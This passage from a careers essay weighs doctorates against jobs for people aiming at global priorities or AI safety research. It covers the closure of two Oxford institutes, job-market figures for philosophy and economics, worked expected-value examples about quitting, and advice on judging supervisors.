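In its early years, the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. One large contract came from the reinsurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophe. The question was useful, but the institute later passed it on because it did not fit well. Between 2005 and 2016, 60 per cent of the institute's money came from the Oxford Martin School, founded by the donor James Martin,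 and 20 per cent each from Amlin and private donors.

The institute had plenty of money after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the 2018 gift was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received at the time. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze it. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get it into the institute's account, an amount of work that one administrator jokingly named "the Oxford."

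In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and researchers drifted away. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that the faculty has not published its reasons. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers how best to structure its research, and that this had led it to close the institute.

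Sandberg accepts some of the blame, writing that the institute put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how its messages would sound to colleagues, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Even so, the institute was well funded and failed because of its relationship with its host. A researcher considering a job at a university centre should ask who employs the staff and who can stop the hiring, as well as how long the grant lasts.

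The host also restricted who could work there. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire a senior person from a discipline other than philosophy, and that the rules favoured people with postdocs at elite universities. Contracts lasted two or three years, and the institute offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired. It chose short contracts because the university made it so hard to dismiss anyone, and they let it take a chance on unusual candidates, but such a low chance of renewal is a poor prospect for a researcher with a family.

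The institute's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, where Wehner later held a fellowship. The centre has continued to operate since the institute closed.

### The Global Priorities Institute and groups outside universities

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason. Unlike Bostrom's institute, it aimed to publish in ordinary journals, and its researchers' work appeared in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, one of several funders, made a grant in February 2023 and later recommended two more, worth £2,395,000 in total, for running costs. These are the hardest expense for an institute to cover if a big donor leaves, but there is no public evidence that this happened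 here.

The institute's most useful legacy for students may be the people it trained. Its economics programme hired predocs, who work as research assistants for a year or two before applying for doctorates. Its farewell page lists 14 later placements for them, including at Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics. The predocs were surely strong when they arrived, but they left with doctoral places that would keep their value after the institute closed. Eva Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute. A professor on leave from a permanent post can return to it if a fragile institute closes, whereas a postdoc has to find another job straight away.

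Most of the remaining employers are outside universities. Forethought, a nonprofit with offices in Oxford and Berkeley, studies the transition to a world with AI more capable than people. In its 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, it asked senior applicants for a strong record of original research and junior applicants for evidence that they had become obsessed with a project and done it well. It did not mention a degree. Junior fellows spend 20 to 50 per cent of their time exploring their own ideas. In Britain they normally earn £80,000 to £105,000, several times a doctoral stipend. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, has a team that works on more traditional questions, such as how to compare causes.

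A university hiring freeze wouldn't stop these groups from recruiting, but a donor's change of mind would hurt them more than it would hurt a tenured professor. Their flexibility about credentials also helps beginners less than it seems to. Forethought says its researchers often have nobody more experienced to ask, and many people would need several years of supervised research before they could work that way.

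### Philosophy and economics compared

The table describes typical doctorates in the two subjects. The lengths are American unless stated otherwise.

| | Philosophy | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5–7 years, including a master's; in Britain 3–4 years after a master's | 5–7 years |
| Courses | Seminars in ethics, theory of knowledge, logic and similar subjects, with essays | About two years: microeconomics, macroeconomics and statistics, then two to four specialisms |
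| What counts most for admission | A piece of original philosophical writing | Mathematics, references and, increasingly, a predoc |
| Research | Mostly alone, often a year for each paper | 3–5 years, often with data and co-authors |
| Main employers | Universities | Universities, central banks, governments, development agencies, companies |
| If the student leaves research | A general sign of ability | A qualification that employers advertise for |

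80,000 Hours' 2019 review *Philosophy academia* estimates the odds of success for people admitted to one of the 15 best philosophy programmes. About 75 per cent finish, and nearly 30 per cent of those get a permanent post at a research university, which is about 22 per cent of those admitted. If three-quarters of this group go on to do useful research, 17 per cent of those admitted succeed. These programmes accept roughly 4 to 8 per cent of applicants, so an applicant's chance of success is between 1 and 2 per cent. The figures are rough, and a philosopher who leaves for a good job in AI policy counts as a failure.

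More recent figures look similar. Lassiter, who tracks philosophy job advertisements, found an average of 217 tenure-track and 302 fixed-term posts a year over a decade. Jennings's data imply roughly 545 new philosophy PhDs a year. Some of the 217 posts are for senior people, and graduates from earlier years also apply for the rest, so most new PhDs can't expect to get one soon.

The economics job market has also weakened recently. The economist John List reported that job listings in late 2025 were 20 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025). Full-time academic posts in the United States fell by 33 per cent and federal government posts by 71 per cent. *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments* (Cawley, Perlman and colleagues, 2025) lists a higher tax on large endowments and the cuts in research grants among that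 year's shocks to universities.

But economists started from a stronger job market. In a University of Arkansas survey of departments, about 90 per cent of new economics PhDs looking for work for the 2025–26 academic year found it, 57 per cent of them in academic institutions. The 90 per cent figure may overstate current prospects, because many of these graduates probably had offers before the listings collapsed, and departments may lose track of those who did badly. The 43 per cent who found work outside academia matter most here, because economists can apply for jobs with "economist" in the title, while philosophers who leave the university usually have to explain why their doctorate is relevant.

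The difference comes from what the students learn. Economics students spend two years learning to model how people respond to incentives and to work out from messy data whether one thing caused another. Central banks need people who can predict the effects of a rise in interest rates, and online marketplaces need people who can design auctions. Philosophy students learn to analyze arguments and write clearly, which is useful almost everywhere, but employers can find those skills in people with many other degrees.

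80,000 Hours thinks philosophy may be the easiest PhD in which to study unusual big-picture topics, because departments give students more freedom to choose what they work on. Economics students have to pass difficult exams in subjects that may never matter to their research, and then persuade an adviser that their thesis counts as economics. AI developers have also hired some philosophers, including Amanda Askell, who went from a philosophy PhD to policy research at OpenAI and then to Anthropic.

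Someone equally good at philosophy and economics should probably choose economics, as 80,000 Hours recommended in its older review. But few people are equally good at both. A student who writes excellent philosophy but struggles with mathematical proofs would gain little from the better job market in economics if they failed the first-year exams.

### Development economics

Economists who study poverty have had the kind of influence that global priorities researchers want. In the 2000s many people in aid believed that charging a small price for a mosquito net made families value it and use it. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested this in Kenya by randomly assigning clinics for pregnant women to offer nets free or at various low prices, so that differences in demand were due to price. Raising the price from zero to 60 US cents reduced the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage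 points. Women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who got them free. The result strengthened the case for giving nets away, which is now the usual practice in mass campaigns.

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for developing this experimental approach to poverty. Banerjee and Duflo had co-founded J-PAL, a research centre at MIT that runs such trials with governments and charities around the world.

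A doctorate matters more here than in almost any other path towards helping poor people. An anonymous contributor to David Reinstein's guide to economics doctorates, published around 2022, thinks the case for one is strongest in global health and development. Employers such as J-PAL, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund reward the degree heavily or require it for some senior posts. Recent graduates often manage the surveys and field staff, but the people who choose the question and design the trial nearly always have doctorates.

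The contributor doesn't think the degree is the fastest way to advance, and Reinstein says people can do good work on these topics at Rethink Priorities without one. There are also fewer jobs than when he wrote the guide. The US government closed USAID, its main aid agency, in 2025, and List reported a fall in federal hiring, which has removed another set of employers.

Global priorities researchers can't copy this success directly. Cohen and Dupas persuaded people because anyone could see how they had got the answer, and other economists could repeat the trial elsewhere. Global priorities researchers can't run a randomized trial on extinction risk, so they have to persuade readers through their arguments and assumptions. Readers who can't judge the argument have more reason to look at who wrote it.

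### Academic standing and journal incentives

80,000 Hours' older review called building the field within academia a vital goal, because universities that accepted it would attract hundreds of other researchers. When the Global Priorities Institute began, academics had not yet explored many of the ideas that effective altruists were acting on. Exploring them in journals gives critics a reason to respond, and a donor spending millions on an idea should want to know that good philosophers have tried to refute it. Thorstad, for example, published two of the more serious challenges to the importance of preventing extinction, one in *Ethics* and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, while arguing with colleagues who disagreed.

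Academic standing also seems to get people heard. Eight people from the Future of Humanity Institute gave presentations to the British parliament. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* there, advised the UN Secretary-General's office on extinction risk, and the British prime minister quoted his book at the General Assembly. In its closing statement, the Institute said that leading AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics that once barely survived at the edge of one philosophy department. Lassiter found that the share of philosophy job advertisements mentioning AI or related terms rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025, though chatbots would have caused much of that rise even without the work at Oxford.

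The institute's influence came largely through books and direct contact with officials. Sandberg writes that its culture played down credentials and conventional academic career-building. But its staff still had an Oxford affiliation, and it is unclear how many invitations they would have received without it. A new PhD at a less famous university benefits less from their affiliation, even after publishing in good journals.

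Philosophers also advance by defending new and clever claims, and 80,000 Hours points out that defending a conventional view or applying existing work earns less credit even when it would be more useful. For example, a foundation might need to know whether the usual arguments for helping animals still hold for shrimp. A careful paper concluding that they do might be very valuable to the foundation but nearly unpublishable. Philosophy papers can also take a year to write and from six months to a few years to appear, so a student's first publications may come too late to affect a decision about AI.

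Economists disagree about how much this matters in their subject. Reinstein warns that students come to care about top publications for their own sake, and that they may have to justify their work by its relevance to American policy. Trammell, who contributed to the same guide, thinks this often-lamented tension barely exists for the next student who wants to do useful work. Jones published his model of AI and extinction in a leading journal, *American Economic Review: Insights*, but he was already famous for his work on growth. A second-year student would find it harder to persuade an adviser that the topic was a safe choice.

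80,000 Hours suggests that philosophers whose careers would suffer from working on unusual questions might wait until they have tenure to take them up. By its figures, tenure typically takes 5 to 7 years of doctoral study, 2 or 3 in short-term posts and 5 to 9 on the tenure track. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 would get tenure between 2039 and 2046, after several of the forecast dates for very capable AI. Waiting makes sense for lasting questions, such as how to count future people, but hardly for the question of what governments should do about AI in the next five years. 80,000 Hours now guesses that people can usually do the more urgent work better in a dedicated group outside the university.

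For students who choose the academic route, much depends on the adviser. Reinstein's anonymous contributor suggests looking for a department with at least three professors whose fields, methods or values appeal to the student, or two if they are senior and have tenure. Applicants could also send one of these professors a page on the most unusual question they hope to study and ask whether it could be a thesis chapter.

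## Choosing for a particular person and a particular offer

An applicant's best offer may not be of the kind that general advice favours. Gleave thinks future research leads should do a doctorate by default, but he advises them to look for jobs and doctoral places at the same time, because the best option of one kind is usually far better than a typical option of the other. If he is right, knowing whether a doctorate beats a job on average is fairly little help to an applicant.

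### How much offers differ

Economics has some of the best figures on how widely results vary among people who trained in the same place. In *The research productivity of new PhDs in economics*, Conley and Onder (2014) studied people who earned doctorates in North America between 1986 and 2000, and converted their publications into equivalents of an article in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. Six years after graduating, the median graduate of a top-ten department had published the equivalent of less than 0.03 of an article, too little to earn tenure almost anywhere. Graduates at the 85th percentile at Carnegie Mellon had published more than those at the same percentile at Chicago, Stanford or Berkeley.

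In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) linked the theses of roughly 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities to their later publications. Nearly 70 per cent of Princeton's graduates eventually published in one of about 137 influential journals, compared with under 50 per cent of Chicago's.

Results vary widely outside universities too. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, note that the top 0.5 per cent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. But 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) warns that people often oversell such differences. Some of the spread comes from luck, or from qualities nobody could have seen beforehand, so applicants can choose a department but not where they will end up among its graduates.

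Besides a wide spread of results, Gleave's claim therefore requires that the offers open to one person differ a lot in what they would do for that person, and that the person can tell which are better. Suppose doctoral places are worth 100 to Sam on average and jobs are worth 110, and Sam has one offer of each kind. If the standard deviation within each kind is 20, the doctorate is the better offer 36 per cent of the time. If it is 5, that falls to 8 per cent, and Sam could follow the general advice with little risk.

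Sam also has to judge the offers. Suppose the doctorate looks worth 130 and the job 115, when the averages for such offers are 100 and 110. If half the variation in Sam's impressions reflects real differences, Sam should count only half of each offer's difference from its average, which gives 115 for the doctorate and 112.5 for the job. If only a quarter does, the figures are 107.5 and about 111, and the job looks better. General advice therefore matters most to people who know little about their offers. An applicant can often learn a good deal by asking around for a few days.

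Averages also help people decide where to look first, and sometimes they are enough to make the choice. For example, a good job at a start-up does not qualify anyone for a chair in philosophy. In other cases, the particular person probably matters more than the average. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen suspected that personal fit matters much more for a doctorate than for the average career choice.

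### Applying before deciding

In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Chughtai (2024) advises junior AI safety researchers without firm plans to apply even if they doubt they want a doctorate. He applied after about a year of technical safety work and got several good offers. He remained unsure for much of the year, and although he gradually became keener on the idea, he still thought he might not go.

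His argument depends on the timing of applications. Many American programmes close applications on 15 December or earlier, and students start the following autumn. Someone who misses the round at the end of 2026 usually cannot start until autumn 2028. An applicant has most of a year to look for jobs, try a fellowship or change their mind, and then makes the choice with an offer.

Chughtai estimates that applying for doctoral places takes at least a few days of full-time work, and up to a few weeks for careful applications to many places, plus about $80 per application. Two weeks is roughly 0.4 per cent of ten years' work. If a good doctoral place would make those ten years 15 per cent more valuable, applying is worthwhile for anyone with more than about a 3 per cent chance of getting such a place and taking it.

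Some of his readers thought he had made it sound too easy. One asked two chatbots how long a single application would take, and they estimated 37 to 59 hours. People who had applied thought this was far too high, and one had finished an application in two weeks and got an offer. Much of the work goes into the first application, since applicants can adapt the same statement for other universities. The slowest part is getting letters of recommendation, and applicants can help their referees by sending notes on their work together.

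Readers also disagreed about whether to send many similar applications or a few tailored ones. A chemist who tailored each application did well, while better-qualified acquaintances who spent less time on each had more rejections. The right approach probably depends on who makes the admission decision. In some parts of biology a single professor admits the student, so it makes sense to tailor the application to that professor. Many computer science departments admit students before the students choose an adviser, which makes applying widely more sensible.

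Chughtai would not urge everyone to apply. People who have tried research and disliked it have better uses for their time, and those without research experience or strong letters may struggle to get into a good programme. He also overstates how long an applicant can wait. A student can still withdraw before September, but American universities generally expect an answer to a funded offer by 15 April. Someone still undecided in the summer has probably already accepted, and the professor may have turned another applicant away. Chughtai recommends telling the adviser about any doubts.

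### What the freedom to leave is worth

A student can also leave after starting. Suppose a job is worth 100, and a doctorate has a 40 per cent chance of going well, in which case it is worth 160. Otherwise it is worth 50 if the student finishes, or 85 if the student leaves after a year and takes a job.

| Plan | If it goes well (40%) | If it goes badly (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | – | – | 100 |
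| Start the doctorate and finish regardless | 160 | 50 | 94 |
| Start the doctorate and leave after a year if it goes badly | 160 | 85 | 115 |

With these invented numbers, a student who would leave a programme that was going badly should take the place if the chance of its going well is above 20 per cent. The threshold rises to 45 per cent for a student who would stay whatever happened.

Many people who intend to leave a doctorate if it goes badly will not. If only half of those whose doctorates go badly leave after a year, the expected value of starting one falls from 115 to 104.5. If fewer than about 29 per cent do, the job is the better choice. Delay also matters. If leaving is worth 10 points less for each further year the student stays, a student who takes three and a half years to leave loses the whole advantage over the job.

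There is some evidence that people stay too long. Andreasen (2025), in *No-fault divorces needed when PhD supervision turns toxic*, cites a Norwegian survey in which 12 per cent of doctoral candidates were dissatisfied with their supervision, and only about one in ten of those had changed supervisor. In Britain, HEPI's *PhD Life* (2020) found that 23 per cent of respondents would choose a different supervisor if they were starting again. Quitting is a bigger step than changing supervisor, so it is probably harder still, although some of the dissatisfied candidates may have been right not to change.

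Andreasen interviewed 106 candidates at Norwegian institutions who had set out to change supervisors. They had feared losing references, getting a reputation as difficult, or losing access to their own data, and some supervisors had made such threats openly. Most of those who changed said their mental health and progress improved. He didn't interview people who had stayed, so the study can't show how they would have fared, but it suggests that a student in trouble should consider moving within the university before leaving it.

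Leaving too readily is also a mistake. Nearly every doctorate has bad months, and if a quarter of the students whose doctorates would have gone well leave after a year, the plan's value drops from 115 to 107.5. On these numbers, a student who has finished the first year should leave only if the chance of the doctorate going well is below about a third. A student who puts that chance at 40 per cent should stay, even though 40 per cent would have been too low to justify starting for someone who would never quit.

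The table leaves out two other drawbacks of dropping out. A student who leaves a poor doctoral programme may find it hard to get a place on a good one later. And Chughtai warns that the student's adviser may be upset, which could make it harder for the next safety researcher who applies.

A promise to reconsider, like the one Wehner made to himself, is easier to keep if it has a date and a test. Before starting, a student might write down that by the end of the second year they should have led one project, want to do the next one, and have received useful comments from their supervisor on a draft. They could give the note to a friend outside the university, who has no reason to want them to stay.

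### Judging a supervisor and a programme

*Nature*'s 2025 survey asked doctoral students for one piece of advice to someone considering a PhD. The most common advice, given in 20 per cent of the 2,131 answers, was to choose a good supervisor (Powell 2025, *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape*). Another 15 per cent were to think about whether a PhD is right for you, and only 8 per cent were about choosing the right laboratory or university. Gleave's questions for anyone with an offer are also mostly about the supervisor: how good they are as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested they are in AI safety, and how free their students are to choose projects. The table adds money and location, which *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also tells applicants to check.

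| What to find out | Where to look | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| How good the supervisor's research is | Recent papers, and the opinions of researchers elsewhere | Others can't repeat the results |
| How well the supervisor mentors | Current and former students | Students go for weeks without a meeting |
| Whether the supervisor cares about the problem | Their papers, and their reaction to a one-page proposal | They ask only whether it would get published |
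| Whether students can pursue their own ideas | The first authors of the group's papers, and who thought of each project | No junior student has led anything |
| Who pays, and for what | The offer letter and the grant's description | The grant fixes the thesis topic |
| Who else is nearby | Safety groups, companies or agencies in the same city | Nobody within reach would use the work |

An adviser's record with earlier students is the most obvious evidence, but it is easy to misread because good students seek out successful advisers. Angrist and Diederichs found that this record predicted a new student's publications better than the adviser's own research or number of students did. When the earlier students had averaged one more paper in the influential journals, the new student published about 25 per cent more. But when they compared the same university in periods when it employed more or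 fewer successful advisers, the effects on students were mostly much weaker. The evidence of a real benefit was strongest for advisers who did a lot of research themselves.

Waldinger found large effects among German mathematicians, but the departments he studied ranged from world-leading to weak, while all eight of these economics programmes are excellent. An applicant choosing between two top departments can therefore worry less about which adviser is more famous. A large group is not necessarily a bad sign either. In the economics data, the busiest tenth of advisers accounted for about half of all advising relationships, and their students showed no sign of doing worse.

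An adviser's career stage matters a little for people who want to become professors. In *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, students of early-career advisers had 27.5 per cent higher odds of a faculty post within five years than students of late-career advisers. If 10 in 100 students of late-career advisers got such a post, about 12 in 100 students of early-career advisers would. In most fields, though, students of late-career advisers were more likely to go on working with the adviser's collaborators after graduating. These differences are small enough that what students say about a particular adviser should outweigh them.

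Choosing a supervisor for their expertise seems to help. *Choosing to succeed?* (Pavliuk and Zhuchkova, 2025) uses a 2022 survey of 1,796 doctoral students at Russian universities, 22 per cent of whom reported difficulties with their supervisor. Students who had relied more on the supervisor's expertise in their topic were less likely to report difficulties and more confident of finishing. Those who had relied on friendship or earlier work together also had fewer difficulties, but were no more confident. Students who had chosen a supervisor because nobody else worked on their topic had more difficulties and were less confident. The survey left out people who had already quit, and students who were getting on badly may have remembered their reasons differently. Still, the results support preferring a department with at least two possible supervisors for the student's topic.

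The time a supervisor gives also matters. Nearly half of the American students in Powell's figures spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor, and 72 per cent of them were satisfied with the doctorate, compared with 81 per cent of students who had more time. Some people prefer little supervision, so an applicant should ask how often students meet the supervisor and decide whether that would suit them.

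Applicants learn more by asking a supervisor's students about specific events than about the supervisor's character. "How long did you wait for comments on your last draft?" is harder to evade politely than "Is she supportive?" An applicant could also ask what happened the last time a student worked on something the supervisor disliked. Current students may be discreet because they depend on the supervisor for references. People who left without finishing have less reason to be, and an applicant can often find them by comparing an old copy of the group's web page with the current one.

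Few offers will pass every test, and some problems are easier to fix than others. A student whose supervisor doesn't care about AI safety can get comments on it elsewhere, for example while visiting another group. A patient postdoc can make up for a distracted professor. But a student whose salary comes from a grant for some other topic may have to work on that topic. Freedom is worth most to people who can already run a project, so those who can't yet should put mentoring first.

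### Testing fit cheaply

A person can try research for a few months before starting a PhD. Gleave suggests writing a bachelor's or master's thesis, or working briefly as a research assistant after graduating, and talking to PhD students at the universities under consideration. He says anyone who still expects to dislike a PhD after that is probably right. Research assistants mostly carry out other people's ideas, so the job is a weak test of whether someone can choose their own, but professors usually design these projects to be publishable and can write a strong reference afterwards. A fellowship is another way to test research, and fellows usually have more say in the project.

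How someone reacted to a month in which nothing worked is more informative than whether they enjoyed the work overall. It is a good sign if they kept thinking of other things to try or found they could ask for help.

In the worked example, a test before the doctorate is most valuable to people who know they would find it hard to quit, because they need better odds before they start. For someone who would quit readily, the first year of the doctorate is already a paid test, and an earlier test changes the decision only if it shows that the chance of success is very low.

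Gleave points out that starting a doctorate feels like getting richer to people coming straight from university, but means a large pay cut for those who have first tested themselves in a well-paid company job. He advises them to set a fairly strict budget while they are earning, so that they can still afford to take up a place.

### Keeping one's aims during the doctorate

Someone who starts a doctorate to reduce a particular danger spends years among colleagues who congratulate students on papers at famous conferences, but seldom on a short memo that changed a regulator's mind. Without deciding to, the student may come to want what the department rewards, and may graduate knowing less about the original problem than friends who went straight to work on it.

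Powell reports that 37 per cent of students had become more likely to pursue an academic career since starting their PhD, and 34 per cent less likely. Many had presumably learned something about research or themselves. But students can't easily tell that kind of change from gradually adopting other people's goals, which is a reason to write down their original aims.

Academics are under pressure to publish, but researchers elsewhere face similar pressure. Company researchers have to please managers, and independent researchers have to please funders, who may see only the finished write-up and can't tell a good idea that failed from a bad attempt. Doctoral students have more protection than most, because universities rarely dismiss them and at the end they only have to convince a few experts that their work was good. Most of the pressure to publish comes from the academic job market, so students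 who don't want an academic job can ignore much of it, though they may still need a couple of strong papers to impress an employer.

*How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a guide by a doctoral student, recommends writing a research agenda that differs from the supervisor's. The agenda should explain why the work would reduce the risks from AI, how it relates to other people's work, and how each current project fits in. The guide suggests spending at least a day on the first draft and returning to it often. If a student can't explain how a project fits the agenda, that is useful to know, even if they finish the project anyway.

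Finishing a paper that matters little for safety can still be reasonable. The guide treats some publishing as a trade, in which a student does work that other researchers value and those researchers become readier to listen to the student's own ideas. The danger is forgetting that it was a trade. A student who knows they are improving an image classifier only to please a co-author loses a few months, but one who talks themselves into believing that the classifier matters for safety may spend the rest of the doctorate on it. For beginners, the guide suggests a more honest reason to take on a side topic, which is that it might help them understand safety better.

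It also recommends having one main project and one side project at a time, and reviewing progress now and then. At each review, a student could ask whether they would accept their place if someone offered it today. Regular contact with people who work on the problem outside the university makes the answer more reliable, because they know what has changed since the student started.

Few students can get strong papers, rare skills, useful contacts and a quick degree all at once, so the written aims should also record which of these the student is willing to give up. The supervisor may well have different priorities. If one of Gleave's readers could give a prospective graduate student only one line of advice, it would be that "you don't actually have to do what the professor says".
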